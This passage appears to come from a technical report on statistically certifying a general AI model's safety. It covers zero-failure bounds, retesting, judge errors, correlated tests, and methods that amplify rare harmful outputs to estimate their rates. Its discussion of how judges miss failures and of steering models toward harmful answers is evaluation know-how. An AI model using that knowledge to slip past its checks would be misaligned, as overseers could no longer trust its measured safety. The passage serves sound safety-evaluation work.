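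The estimate is much less useful for very rare failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution, with a margin of error proportional to one over the square root of the number of tests. For 10,000 tests and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 0.05, more than fifty times the estimate. Typical errors are smaller, since a count of nine would usually vary by about three between rounds. But to guarantee a margin of 10^-6, the company would need about 26 trillion tests. If no fault appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though faults may remain.

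The estimate also depends on how testers sort the failures. If they treat each of the 164 harmful answers as its own kind, every kind appears once and the estimate is 0.0164, but if they group them all under "dangerous advice", no kind appears once and the estimate is zero. In ordinary software, a programmer can often decide how to group failures by finding the faulty line of code, but a language model's failures can't be traced to a line of code in this way.

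### Whether one repair can remove many failures

If each repair removes exactly one fault, failures that arise from unusual combinations of circumstances are almost impossible to eliminate. A system with 100 components has about 1.2 billion combinations of six. If each combination can fail in its own way, repairing one fixes none of the others. Suppose that such combinations cause 30 percent of the system's failures. Even if a team repaired a million of them and all faults of other kinds, the system would still fail almost 30 percent as often as before.

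However, many different failures can share a cause. A self-driving car that misjudges the speed of cyclists will go wrong in countless street scenes, and engineers could improve its behavior in all of them by correcting that one weakness. *SkillSmith* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI agents, gives a simple model of the gain from repairing a shared defect jointly. If k skills share a defect and a separate repair succeeds with probability p_s per attempt, repairing them one by one takes k/p_s attempts on average. A joint repair that succeeds with probability p_b per attempt takes 1/p_b. For 50 skills, separate repairs that work half the time take an average of 100 attempts in total, while a joint repair that works only one time in twenty takes an average of 20.

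In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue that failures often share causes when a language model does a narrow job, such as reviewing contracts under one country's law. They cite a study of 14 models in which two error types covered 86 percent of failures on a set of programming problems. They also note that giving a model a tool for running code can remove errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates all at once.

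The 86 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the two types was the assertion error. In such tests, that generally means only that the program gave a wrong result, which can have any number of causes. Arbuzov and colleagues call such categories a noisy proxy for the underlying causes. Their optimism also does not extend to general-purpose systems, where they argue that new kinds of failure can keep appearing without limit. Even in a narrow field, they estimate that finding five more kinds may require about 15 times as many observed failures, and ten more about 220 times as many. A company might therefore be able to certify a contract reviewer this way long before it could certify the general assistant.

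Repairs can also create faults. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair could make a program worse by any amount, and that developers can gain confidence in a repair only by running the program for a long time afterwards. According to the study by Adams, developers of some large systems eventually reach a point where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good. Suppose each late repair removes a fault that appears once in a million uses, but one repair in a hundred introduces a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses. On average, each repair then adds as much to the failure rate as it removes, 10^-6 per use, so further repair doesn't make the program more reliable.

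Bishop and Bloomfield are less worried, because the same limit applies to new faults as to old ones. With enough further use, a new fault will either appear or prove too rare to matter much. Beale's Linux figures give this view some support. He found that 100 fixes led to about 7.6 further fixes within two years. If those needed fixing at the same rate, the whole chain would add only about 8 percent to the work. But an authority would have to wait for the further use, and failures in the meantime would affect real people.

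Retraining a language model changes numbers throughout the model, so its effects may spread further than those of a small code change. A single example might teach a general rule that removes thousands of failures, or the retraining might fail to fix even its target. In December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo announced a recall over cars that illegally passed school buses, saying it believed recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported another violation in mid-January, bringing the total to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The fixes did not end the violations, though the total is not enough to tell whether they became rarer. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of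 Safety*, suspects that the difficulty comes from training one network to do the whole driving task, which makes it hard to work out what data would correct a particular fault.

An authority should therefore not accept a list of repaired failures as a measure of progress. For each repair, the company could show results on new inputs of the same kind, to test whether the repair generalised, and on all the inputs the assistant previously handled safely.

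### When a few failures do most of the harm

When harm is heavy-tailed, even a large sample of failures can give a badly wrong estimate of the average harm. Suppose that 9,999 out of 10,000 serious failures do one unit of harm each, and the remaining one is a disaster that does a million units. The true average is about 101, but a sample of 1,000 failures cannot have an average close to that. The sample has a 90 percent chance of containing no disaster, in which case its average is 1, about a hundred times too low. If it contains one disaster, its average is about 1,001, roughly ten times too high.

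The sample average is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out over many repeated samples, but an authority usually sees only one sample. In the most likely case, all 1,000 failures in that sample did the same harm, so the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero and the authority sees no sign of a problem in the data. Koopman compares severe car crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million tickets from the American lottery Powerball would almost certainly find no jackpot winner, because the odds of winning the jackpot are about 1 in 292 million.

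In theory the average can even be infinite. Suppose a fire insurer's claims follow a power law, with the probability density of a claim of size x proportional to 1/x². Every claim is finite, but very large ones are just common enough to make the expected claim infinite. Even if the insurer prevented the kinds of fire that happen every year or every decade, its expected loss would still be infinite.

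Real losses have a ceiling, which makes the expected loss finite. An insurer, for example, cannot owe more than the sum of its policy limits. But the sample average can still be useless, as it was in the disaster example, where losses were capped at a million units. Disasters also caused 99 percent of the harm in that example, so eliminating every minor failure would have removed only 1 percent of it. A ceiling also doesn't help with the 100,000 rare surprises on the road, which are a problem because there are so many of them, even if each causes only modest harm.

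A low limit on harm would help more, and an authority can sometimes impose one. For example, a reliable payment monitor could cap what a user loses in a day. The harm from dangerous advice has no comparable limit, so the authority would need a separate requirement for disasters. Brady and colleagues note that their calculations apply to any one class of bug, such as bugs that could kill, as long as the class is defined consistently and contains enough bugs. But disasters are much rarer than other serious failures. If p is 10^-6 and one serious failure in 10,000 is a disaster, the company would have to run ten billion tests to expect to see one.

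## What a test run without failures shows

Suppose testers draw 3,000 prompts from the operational distribution and the judge finds no serious failure in the assistant's answers. A high failure probability p would make this result unlikely, so the company can rule out high values of p with a stated degree of confidence, though it cannot conclude that p is zero.

### The zero-failure bound

If the tests are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n. For 95 percent confidence, testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

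(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the upper confidence bound after n clean tests. For 99 percent confidence, 0.01 takes the place of 0.05 and the bound becomes 4.6/n. The 3,000 clean prompts therefore support the claim that p is at most one in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. The table gives the total number of tests that brings the bound down to a given threshold, with no failures and with exactly one:

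| Threshold | No failures, 95% | No failures, 99% | One failure, 95% | One failure, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 | 6,636 |
| 10^-6 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 6.6 million |
| 10^-9 | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.6 billion |

If the authority will accept an average of one serious failure a day, the company needs to test about three days' worth of uses without a serious failure, which is 3 million uses at launch and 3 billion at full scale. If the authority will accept only one a year, the company needs to test about three years' worth.

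The 95 percent means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, the bound would fall below the true p in at most 5 percent of the repetitions. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that p is below the bound, because that chance also depends on what people knew about the assistant beforehand. The bound applies only to the mix of inputs that the testers drew from.

A good system can easily fail this kind of test. An assistant whose p is half the threshold has only a 22 percent chance of completing the 95 percent test without a failure. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, its p must be about 1/58 of the threshold.

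Statisticians often choose a sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. It limits the chance that the observed failure rate falls short of the true one by d or more to at most e^(−2nd²). If d is the threshold and a is the accepted chance of error, the number of tests is

n = ln(1/a) / (2d²).

For a threshold of 10^-9 at 99 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 2.3 × 10^18 tests, while the exact calculation requires 4.6 × 10^9. At a billion tests a day, the first would take about six million years and the second about five days. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more tests because it has to hold for every possible failure rate, including 50 percent, where observed rates vary most from sample to sample. When failures are rare, observed rates vary far less. A claim that testing for a low failure rate is impractical may therefore depend on which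 formula was used.

### Testing again after a failure

The obvious response to a failed test is to fix the fault and run the same test again. Littlewood and Wright examined this policy in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997), after one of them had taken part in discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The utility company had volunteered to show that the software would fail on at most one in 1,000 demands, meaning situations in which the reactor must shut down. This fairly modest figure was enough because the plant had other defences, including a simple backup system without software. A simulator would produce 5,000 realistic demands, and the software had to handle all of them correctly. Nobody would accept a reactor system with a known fault, so any failure would stop the test until engineers had removed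 its cause.

Running the same test again after a failure ignores the failure, which may be a sign of poor work or excessive complexity. The repeated test looks cautious because it also gives the software no credit for its earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright point out that a system retested often enough would eventually pass, even if nobody fixed anything.

Repeated attempts are a serious problem for AI certification because a company can produce many versions of a model cheaply. A version whose failure probability p equals the threshold passes a 95 percent test one time in twenty. If the company submits 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 51 percent. An authority should therefore ask for the results of every attempt.

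Littlewood and Wright propose keeping a running total instead. They begin with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before testing, and require a 99 percent probability that p is below 10^-3. The software must then complete 4,602 demands in total if it never fails, 6,635 if it fails once, 8,402 if it fails twice and 18,778 if it fails nine times. If its first failure is on the first demand, it must complete another 6,634 demands without failure. If its first failure is on the 4,602nd, it must complete another 2,033.

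Their rule gives no credit for the repair, but it assumes that the repair did no harm. That assumption is weaker for a language model, since retraining can change its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the fault. When assessing the new version, a cautious authority might count the old version's failures but not its successes.

### How long the tests take

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, turned numbers of tests into time. They modelled control software that receives K inputs per unit of time and fails on each with probability p. Over a period t, the chance of at least one failure is

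1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp).

Suppose that the software in an aircraft may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 during a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, p can be no higher than 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. If the software only just meets the requirement, its average time to failure is about 10^10 hours. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure:

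| Copies under test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli acknowledge that even these figures are too low for a proper test, because a single failure gives a very poor estimate. Reaching 95 percent confidence from a run with no failures would take three times as long. They also thought that such systems would usually be too expensive to make more than ten copies.

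Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. The expected wait for a failure is the number of inputs in a mission times the time needed to test each one, divided by the permitted failure probability. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait is 1.14 million years for software that receives ten inputs a second, 31.7 years for software that receives one an hour, and 16 days for software that receives one a month. Butler and Finelli did not expect this exception to help much. Engineers can't choose how often a flight control system receives inputs, and slower systems usually do more work on each one. Someone also has to check every answer, which may take longer than producing it.

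Parts of the assistant's work may fit the exception. Its copies are cheap compared with flight computers, and a company could plausibly run 10,000 at once. The time needed for a clean run at 95 percent confidence then depends on the length of the task:

| Task | For a threshold of 10^-6 | For a threshold of 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Short query (5 seconds) | 25 minutes | 17 days |
| Short agent task (5 minutes) | 25 hours | 2.9 years |
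| Day-long agent task | 300 days | 820 years |

For short queries, then, computing time is not a serious obstacle even at 10^-9. For day-long tasks, the company would probably replace the model before it finished testing at 10^-6. Long tasks are also hard to speed up, because an agent may have to wait for people to reply or for a delivery to arrive. Testers can simulate these events, but then the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

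Cars on public roads cannot go faster than traffic, so the exception does not apply to them. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that the death rate for self-driving cars is no higher, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

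Showing that the cars are better is much harder. If their true death rate were 20 percent below the human one, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years, to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference. An advantage of 5 percent would take 215 billion miles. A larger fleet would save time but would have to cover the same number of miles. The human rate also changes over such long periods, and in 1994 it was 1.73. For reported crashes of all kinds, which are far more common than deaths, 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers, and the fleet could cover them in a month. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish safety for deaths and injuries, and they call for other methods, such as simulation and accelerated testing.

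### How errors by the judge weaken the test

A person who spent ten seconds on each of 3 billion answers would need more than 4,000 working years, so a program has to do most of the judging. In the reactor case, everyone accepted that the testers could tell whether the software had handled each demand correctly, but nobody can take this for granted with a language model's answers.

The bound is looser if the judge misses failures. If it catches only a share s of them, a run with no flagged failures bounds s · p, so the bound on p becomes 3/(s · n). For example, if the judge catches a tenth of all failures, 3 million tests with none flagged support a bound on p of only 10^-5 instead of 10^-6.

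The company can estimate s by giving the judge answers already known to be failures. By the same arithmetic, if the judge catches all of 300 known failures, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the judge misses at most 1 percent of failures like those. But these are failures that people have already learned to recognise. If the judge can never detect a subtle kind of bad medical advice, a clean run of any length gives no information about how often the system gives such advice.

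The judge can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million tests, while a true failure rate of 10^-6 would produce perhaps three real failures. Even a perfect assistant would almost never complete a run without flags, so the company can't apply the zero-failure bound to the judge's raw results.

The company also cannot simply subtract the expected number of false alarms, because the actual number would typically vary by about 55 from one run to the next, far more than the three failures it is looking for. To make the failures stand out from this variation, it would need around 2.7 billion tests instead of 3 million. It would also have to know the judge's false alarm rate to better than one part in 1,000.

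The test can still work if people check every flagged answer. At a minute each, 3,000 answers take 50 hours. A threshold of 10^-9, with 3 billion tests, would produce 3 million flags and require about 25 years of full-time work, which a large company could still afford. However, reviewers will sometimes dismiss a real failure, especially when almost everything they read is harmless, and each such mistake lowers s. They also don't see the answers that the judge passed, so they can't catch the failures it missed.

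### From a clean record to a forecast

An official may care less about a bound on p than about the chance of a failure in the next week or year. Littlewood and Wright regard this as a weakness of confidence bounds. Someone who is 99 percent sure that p is below 10^-3 may start to treat p as 10^-3. They call this dangerously misleading, because the remaining 1 percent chance is that p is higher, and it could be anything up to 1.

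Littlewood and Strigini give a direct forecast. Suppose that a system fails at an unknown constant rate r, so that it survives t hours with probability e^(−rt). Before testing, the observer treats all values of r as equally plausible. After t0 hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, gives r the probability density t0 · e^(−r · t0). Averaging e^(−rt) over this density gives

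chance of surviving t more hours = t0 / (t + t0).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, a 9 percent chance of running another 10,000 and a 0.1 percent chance of running another million. The observer can expect an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours only after already seeing a billion.

With a uniform prior, almost the same formula holds when testers count uses instead of hours. After 3 million clean tests, the company can be 95 percent confident that the assistant's p is at most 10^-6, but the chance of getting through a launch day of a million uses without a serious failure is only 3/(1 + 3), or 75 percent. To raise that chance to 99 percent, the company would need 99 million clean tests.

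Littlewood and Strigini concede that their prior is unrealistic. It gives equal weight to every failure rate, however high, although few engineers would expect a finished product to fail every second. But a more reasonable prior helps only if it is already very favourable. In one of their examples, an observer concludes after 1,000 hours of testing without failures that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. The observer had put that chance at 46 percent before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

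Such a strong prior needs its own evidence, and the record of earlier products provides only a little. If all n earlier products met their target and the observer has no other information, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 percent, which is far from near-certainty. This calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Years of use of a company's previous assistant may be weak evidence about a new model, which may have different training data and new abilities.

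Other sources of prior evidence include simple designs, small changes to trusted systems and mathematical proofs. Littlewood and Strigini find each useful but insufficient to demonstrate very low failure rates in complex software, and expect only a modest improvement from combining them. For an AI system, the best source may be a simple safety mechanism such as the payment monitor.

### Taking the least favourable prior

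A full prior assigns a probability to every possible range of p, and few officials could defend so many numbers. An official might reasonably say "I am 90 percent confident that the developers met their target" and be unwilling to say more. Statisticians could fill in the rest of the prior with a convenient curve, but when the tests contain few or no failures, the result may depend heavily on that curve.

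Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. The assessor states only the beliefs that they are prepared to defend, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the lowest confidence after testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied it to RAND's example. Suppose that an assessor has confidence w, before testing, that p is no higher than some ambitious target p_0, and wants to show that p is below a less demanding threshold θ. After a clean run, the least favourable prior places the whole of w exactly at p_0, the worst value that still meets the target. It places the rest just above θ, where a system that misses the threshold is most likely to survive the tests. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence that p is below θ is then

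w(1 − p_0)^n / [w(1 − p_0)^n + (1 − w)(1 − θ)^n].

Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives approximately

n = ln(19(1 − w)/w) / (θ − p_0).

In the example, θ is the human death rate and the target is a hundred times lower. An assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence that the cars meet the target needs 69 million miles without a death instead of RAND's 275 million. One who starts with 10 percent confidence needs 476 million, and one who starts at even odds needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure.

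For the assistant, with a threshold of 10^-6 and a target of 10^-8, the formula gives about 750,000 clean tests if the assessor starts at 90 percent confidence and 5.2 million if the assessor starts at 10 percent. Even this large difference in prior confidence changes the amount of testing only about sevenfold. The lower figure is only as reliable as the reasons for starting at 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's simple safety systems could provide such reasons, because engineers can verify them more easily than the parts that rely on machine learning.

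Conservative inference can also require much more testing than the usual methods. In Salako and Muhammad's earlier work, the assessor accepts only the probabilities that Littlewood and Wright's uniform prior gives to three broad ranges of p, and leaves open how probability is distributed within each range. With the full uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for a 99 percent chance that the next 46 will also be free of failures. With only the three probabilities, the number needed rises to about 39,000 to 47,000, depending on where the ranges are divided. Most of the apparent strength of the original result therefore came from details of the prior that an assessor might find hard to justify.

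### When failure records leave out detail

An assessor who chooses the most cautious prior can still reach an overly optimistic conclusion if the failure records omit information. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad showed this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* for a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car's next move is safe. The monitor can fail by stepping in when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. Some records state which kind of failure occurred, while others give only the total number of failures.

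The missing detail, which kind of failure occurred, makes no difference until there is a failure, but then it greatly affects how much more evidence an assessor needs. In one of their examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who knows only that there was one failure needs roughly ten billion more correct decisions to regain the earlier level of confidence, while an assessor who knows which kind it was needs about ten trillion.

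The detailed record leads to more caution because a good monitor might almost never make that particular kind of mistake, in which case even one is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. An assessor who sees only the total cannot draw this inference. The figure of ten trillion also depends on evidence that neither kind of failure can be rarer than a certain rate. Without that evidence, no number of further successes restores the assessor's confidence.

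When the detail is missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that could have produced the total, and using the worst result. For the assistant, it would be simpler to record from the start whether each failure was dangerous advice, a harmful action or something else.

Their method still assumes the records are accurate, which may not be true for such a monitor. When the monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to simulate it. The same difficulty arises when a safeguard stops an agent mid-task.

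### When the tests are not independent

The test counts so far assume that each test is independent of the others. Suppose the company reaches its 3 million tests by writing 30,000 prompts and rewording each one a hundred times. If all versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the company has effectively run only 30,000 tests, and the bound is 10^-4 instead of 10^-6. The right bound is probably in between, because rewording can change a prompt's elicitation probability considerably. But the company can't claim 10^-6 without showing that the reworded prompts behave like new ones.

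Real systems also fail in clusters. A car that drives into fog may make several mistakes in a row, and an agent that misreads a document early in a task may act on the error for hours. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied the case where an assessor is unsure whether outcomes are independent. In their model, the chance of a failure immediately after another failure can differ from the overall failure probability. When it is higher, both failures and successes cluster.

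In one example, the assessor is 75 percent confident before testing that p is at most 10^-5, and wants to show that it is below 10^-4. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, each clean test adds confidence. If the assessor has any doubt about this, the confidence they can guarantee rises at first, then falls toward zero as clean tests accumulate.

A very long test run without failures can reduce confidence in a system. The system may be reliable, or something may be making the tests succeed together. For instance, the test cases may all be easy in the same way, or the judge may be missing the same failure every time. Even a reliable system with a small failure probability p should fail eventually, so the second explanation becomes relatively more plausible as the run grows longer.

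If the software might be perfect, a long run without failures does not make confidence collapse, because a perfect system never fails. Confidence still stops short of certainty. An assessor who starts by giving a 70 percent chance that the software is perfect and a 10 percent chance that test outcomes cluster can guarantee at most about 87.5 percent confidence, however many clean tests follow. This exception does not apply to a general assistant that testers have already seen fail on some input in scope.

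Salako and Zhao also found that an assessor can be more confident after a few failures than after none. If the failures are isolated, they are evidence against clustering, and they show that the judge can recognise at least some failures.

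## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

If a prompt leads to a failure once in 10,000 answers, a tester who samples 500 answers has a 95 percent chance of seeing no failures. Seeing none shows only that the rate is probably below 60 in 10,000. Researchers have found ways to learn much more from 500 answers. Most of these methods involve deliberately making failures common, measuring how often they occur under those conditions, and calculating the original rate from the result.

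### Importance sampling

Let m(y) be the probability that the model gives the answer y to a certain prompt, and let h(y) be 1 if the judge counts y as a failure and 0 if not. The prompt's elicitation probability is then

e = sum over all answers y of m(y) · h(y).

Now suppose that testers have an altered model that fails much more often and gives the answer y with probability a(y). Multiplying and dividing each term by a(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

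e = sum over all answers y of a(y) · [m(y)/a(y)] · h(y).

This is an average over answers from the altered model, so testers can estimate it by importance sampling. They sample N answers from the altered model, add up the weights m(y)/a(y) of the failures, and divide by N. The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original could.

In the example, e is 10^-4. Suppose that the altered model fails 20 percent of the time, and that the alteration makes every possible failure exactly 2,000 times as likely. Out of 500 answers, about 100 are failures, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 10^-4. The typical error is about 9 percent of e. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million answers to be as precise.

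Real alterations raise some failures more than others, which makes the weights uneven. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the effect. If r is the altered model's failure rate, the squared relative error is

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where D is zero if the alteration multiplies the probability of every failure by the same factor, and grows as the factors diverge. With 500 answers and r = 0.2, the error is 9 percent when D is 0 and 33 percent when D is 10.

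Uneven weights are hard to avoid with language models, because the weight of an answer is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the two models differ by 5 percent on each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. The ideal altered model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original. Every weight would equal e, so one answer would be enough to estimate e, but nobody could build such a model without already knowing e.

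### Building a model that fails more often

The repeated sampling described earlier took 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, or more than three million per model. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid generating that many.

To build the altered model, they compared the original model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on safe and unsafe examples. Adding the average difference to the activations as the model writes makes harmful answers more likely. To keep the importance weights under control, they could blend the altered model with the original, or let the original take over after the opening tokens. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

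The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure rates of around 10^-4. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to innocent questions, and the reduction was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

The evidence is weaker for the lowest rates because Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison any request that produced no failures in 10,000 ordinary answers. They estimate a failure rate of 5 × 10^-12 for one request to the model Phi-4. Checking that estimate directly would require sampling about 200 billion answers to expect one failure.

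Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, with probabilities as low as 10^-9. They chose events whose true probability they could establish in another way, such as certain tokens appearing in a text. They adjusted the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. For token events rarer than 10^-7, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation needed for the adjustment. But with 128 samples per estimate, 5 percent of estimates for a typical event below 10^-7 were still wrong by a factor of about 16 or more. The models were also small by current standards; the larger had 2.6 billion parameters.

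The method needs a signal that points towards the failure, but not examples of the failure itself. If the failure is that an agent obtains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the signal could be the delete command. Many answers containing the command would be harmless, which would waste some samples. A signal that didn't cover one way of deleting data would be a bigger problem, because the altered model might almost never produce failures of that kind.

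### Extrapolating from frequent failures

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimate rare failure rates without reweighting. They blend the scores that a model and a less safe variant of it give to each possible next token. Changing the blend in small steps gives a series of models from the less safe variant to the original. They found that once the failure rate is below 50 percent, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line along this series. If the rate is 10 percent, 1 percent and 0.1 percent at three evenly spaced blends, and the original is three steps past the last, extending the line predicts a rate of 10^-6 for the original.

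The "30×" in the title refers to ranking prompts. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful prompts with which Qwen 3 4B had never complied in 100 answers, and asked which would succeed at least once in 100,000 answers. Their method separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers, and better than importance sampling did. But a method could rank prompts perfectly and still estimate every rate a hundred times too low, so the result is weak evidence that the individual rates are accurate.

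In October 2026, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested the rates themselves. Their method is for failures that fine-tuning, a round of additional training, has made rare. For each possible next token, let d be its log-probability before fine-tuning minus its log-probability afterwards. ALE defines a family of models in which

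log-probability = (log-probability before fine-tuning) + α · d − (a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1).

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the model before fine-tuning. Higher values push the model further in the opposite direction, until the failure is common. ALE then works in three steps:

1. Sample some answers at many values of α, without judging them, and measure how far the model has moved. This helps to find a value at which failures should be common but the failure rate has not yet started to level off.
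2. Judge about 1,000 new answers at that value.
3. Work out from the same answers how steeply the failure rate changes with α, and follow that slope back to the fine-tuned model.

One batch is enough to estimate the slope because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers. The slope of its logarithm is therefore the average, over failing answers, of how fast each answer's log-probability changes with α. Testers can calculate that change for each failure in the batch from its token probabilities.

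In the main example, the model has to write a program that compares two secret codes without revealing anything through its running time. At α = 4.5, 124 out of 1,024 answers failed, or 12 percent. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away. If the failure rate fell fivefold with each step, the fine-tuned model would fail about once in 58,000 answers. If it fell sixfold, the model would fail about once in 157,000, so a modest error in the slope can change the estimate nearly threefold.

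ALE's estimates were still fairly accurate. Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 of them with direct counts, for rates down to a few in 100,000, and 37 were within a factor of three. With the same number of judged answers, ALE's typical error was a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line fitted to several points, as in Pernice and Aranguri's method. All the tests used one model with 8 billion parameters and short programming tasks, so it is unclear whether the slope would be as regular for dangerous medical advice or a long agent task.

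### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

An event with a probability of 10^-5 is hard to observe, but a chain of five events with a probability of 0.1 each is not. If every event in the chain can happen only when the previous one has, the probability of the last is the product

P(F1) · P(F2 given F1) · P(F3 given F2) · ...

Engineers have long used subset simulation to study how structures fail. They score each sample by how close it is to failure, keep the closest tenth, generate variations of those that also meet the cutoff, and repeat. Estimating a failure probability of 10^-5 to within 10 percent takes about 100,000 samples this way, compared with 10 million for ordinary sampling.

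For a bridge, the score might be the load on its weakest part, but there is no obvious measure of how close a chatbot is to giving dangerous advice. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns a score from examples of normal and failed cases. Its first test used a program that reads handwritten digits from distorted images. The true error rate was 0.403 percent. The best versions of the method estimated it to within about 0.001 percentage points, while a traditional score gave 0.96 percent.

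For attacks on a language model, Wang and colleagues based the score on the internal activations of the model that served as judge. Their estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6 percent on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28 percent and they never observed the rare events directly. Instead, they measured the success rate of attacks, which was high, and multiplied it by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000. When they applied the method to a new style of attack without recalibrating it, the error was about 42 percent.

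Splitting can also work within a single answer. In *Weighted Ensemble*, a method by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), the original model starts many answers, and the software pauses them at intervals. It copies partial answers that seem likely to fail and drops some of the others. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 equally weighted partial answers seem likely to fail, so their combined weight is 0.01. The software can replace them with 500 copies that have a weight of 1/50,000 each, and the model then continues each copy differently. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished answers that failed.

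The original model writes every token and copying preserves the total weight, so the estimate is unbiased even if the software misjudges which partial answers are suspicious. Such mistakes only make it less precise. Liu and colleagues also point out that testers can reuse the same answers if the definition of failure changes, which would help an authority that revises its requirements.

### Searching for the region where failures occur

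Failures of cars and drones often occur under an unusual combination of conditions, so engineers alter the distribution of conditions rather than the machine. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) worked with the certification company DNV to develop a way to do this, described in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* summarizes the method as "find, target, certify".

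The method finds failures with a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts from past results which conditions will cause a failure. Most new tests target conditions where the surrogate's predictions are least certain. In one case, a car follows another that may brake suddenly. A simplified calculation had classified a range of speeds and distances as safe, on the assumption that the following car could brake hard. With gentler braking, 0.8 percent of the conditions in that range led to a collision, and these lay in a small region at its edge.

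The final tests draw a share α of conditions from the suspected region and the rest from normal operation. (This α has nothing to do with the one in ALE.) Because normal conditions always make up a share 1 − α of the tests, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). This limit allows Dietrich and colleagues to calculate a genuine upper confidence bound:

A + √(2V · ln(2/β)/N) + 7 · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α)).

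Here A is the average weighted result, V is its variance from test to test, and β is the accepted chance of error. For a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights, a million tests gave a bound of 1.38 percent, compared with 1.43 percent from ordinary testing. The true rate was about 1.37 percent. The surrogate did not identify some of the failures, but the bound was still valid because the normal conditions covered them.

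To calculate the weights, testers must know how likely each condition is in normal operation. Engineers can specify these probabilities for a drone's height and speed, but nobody knows the probability that a user will send the general assistant a particular message.

### Estimating risk from a network's internals

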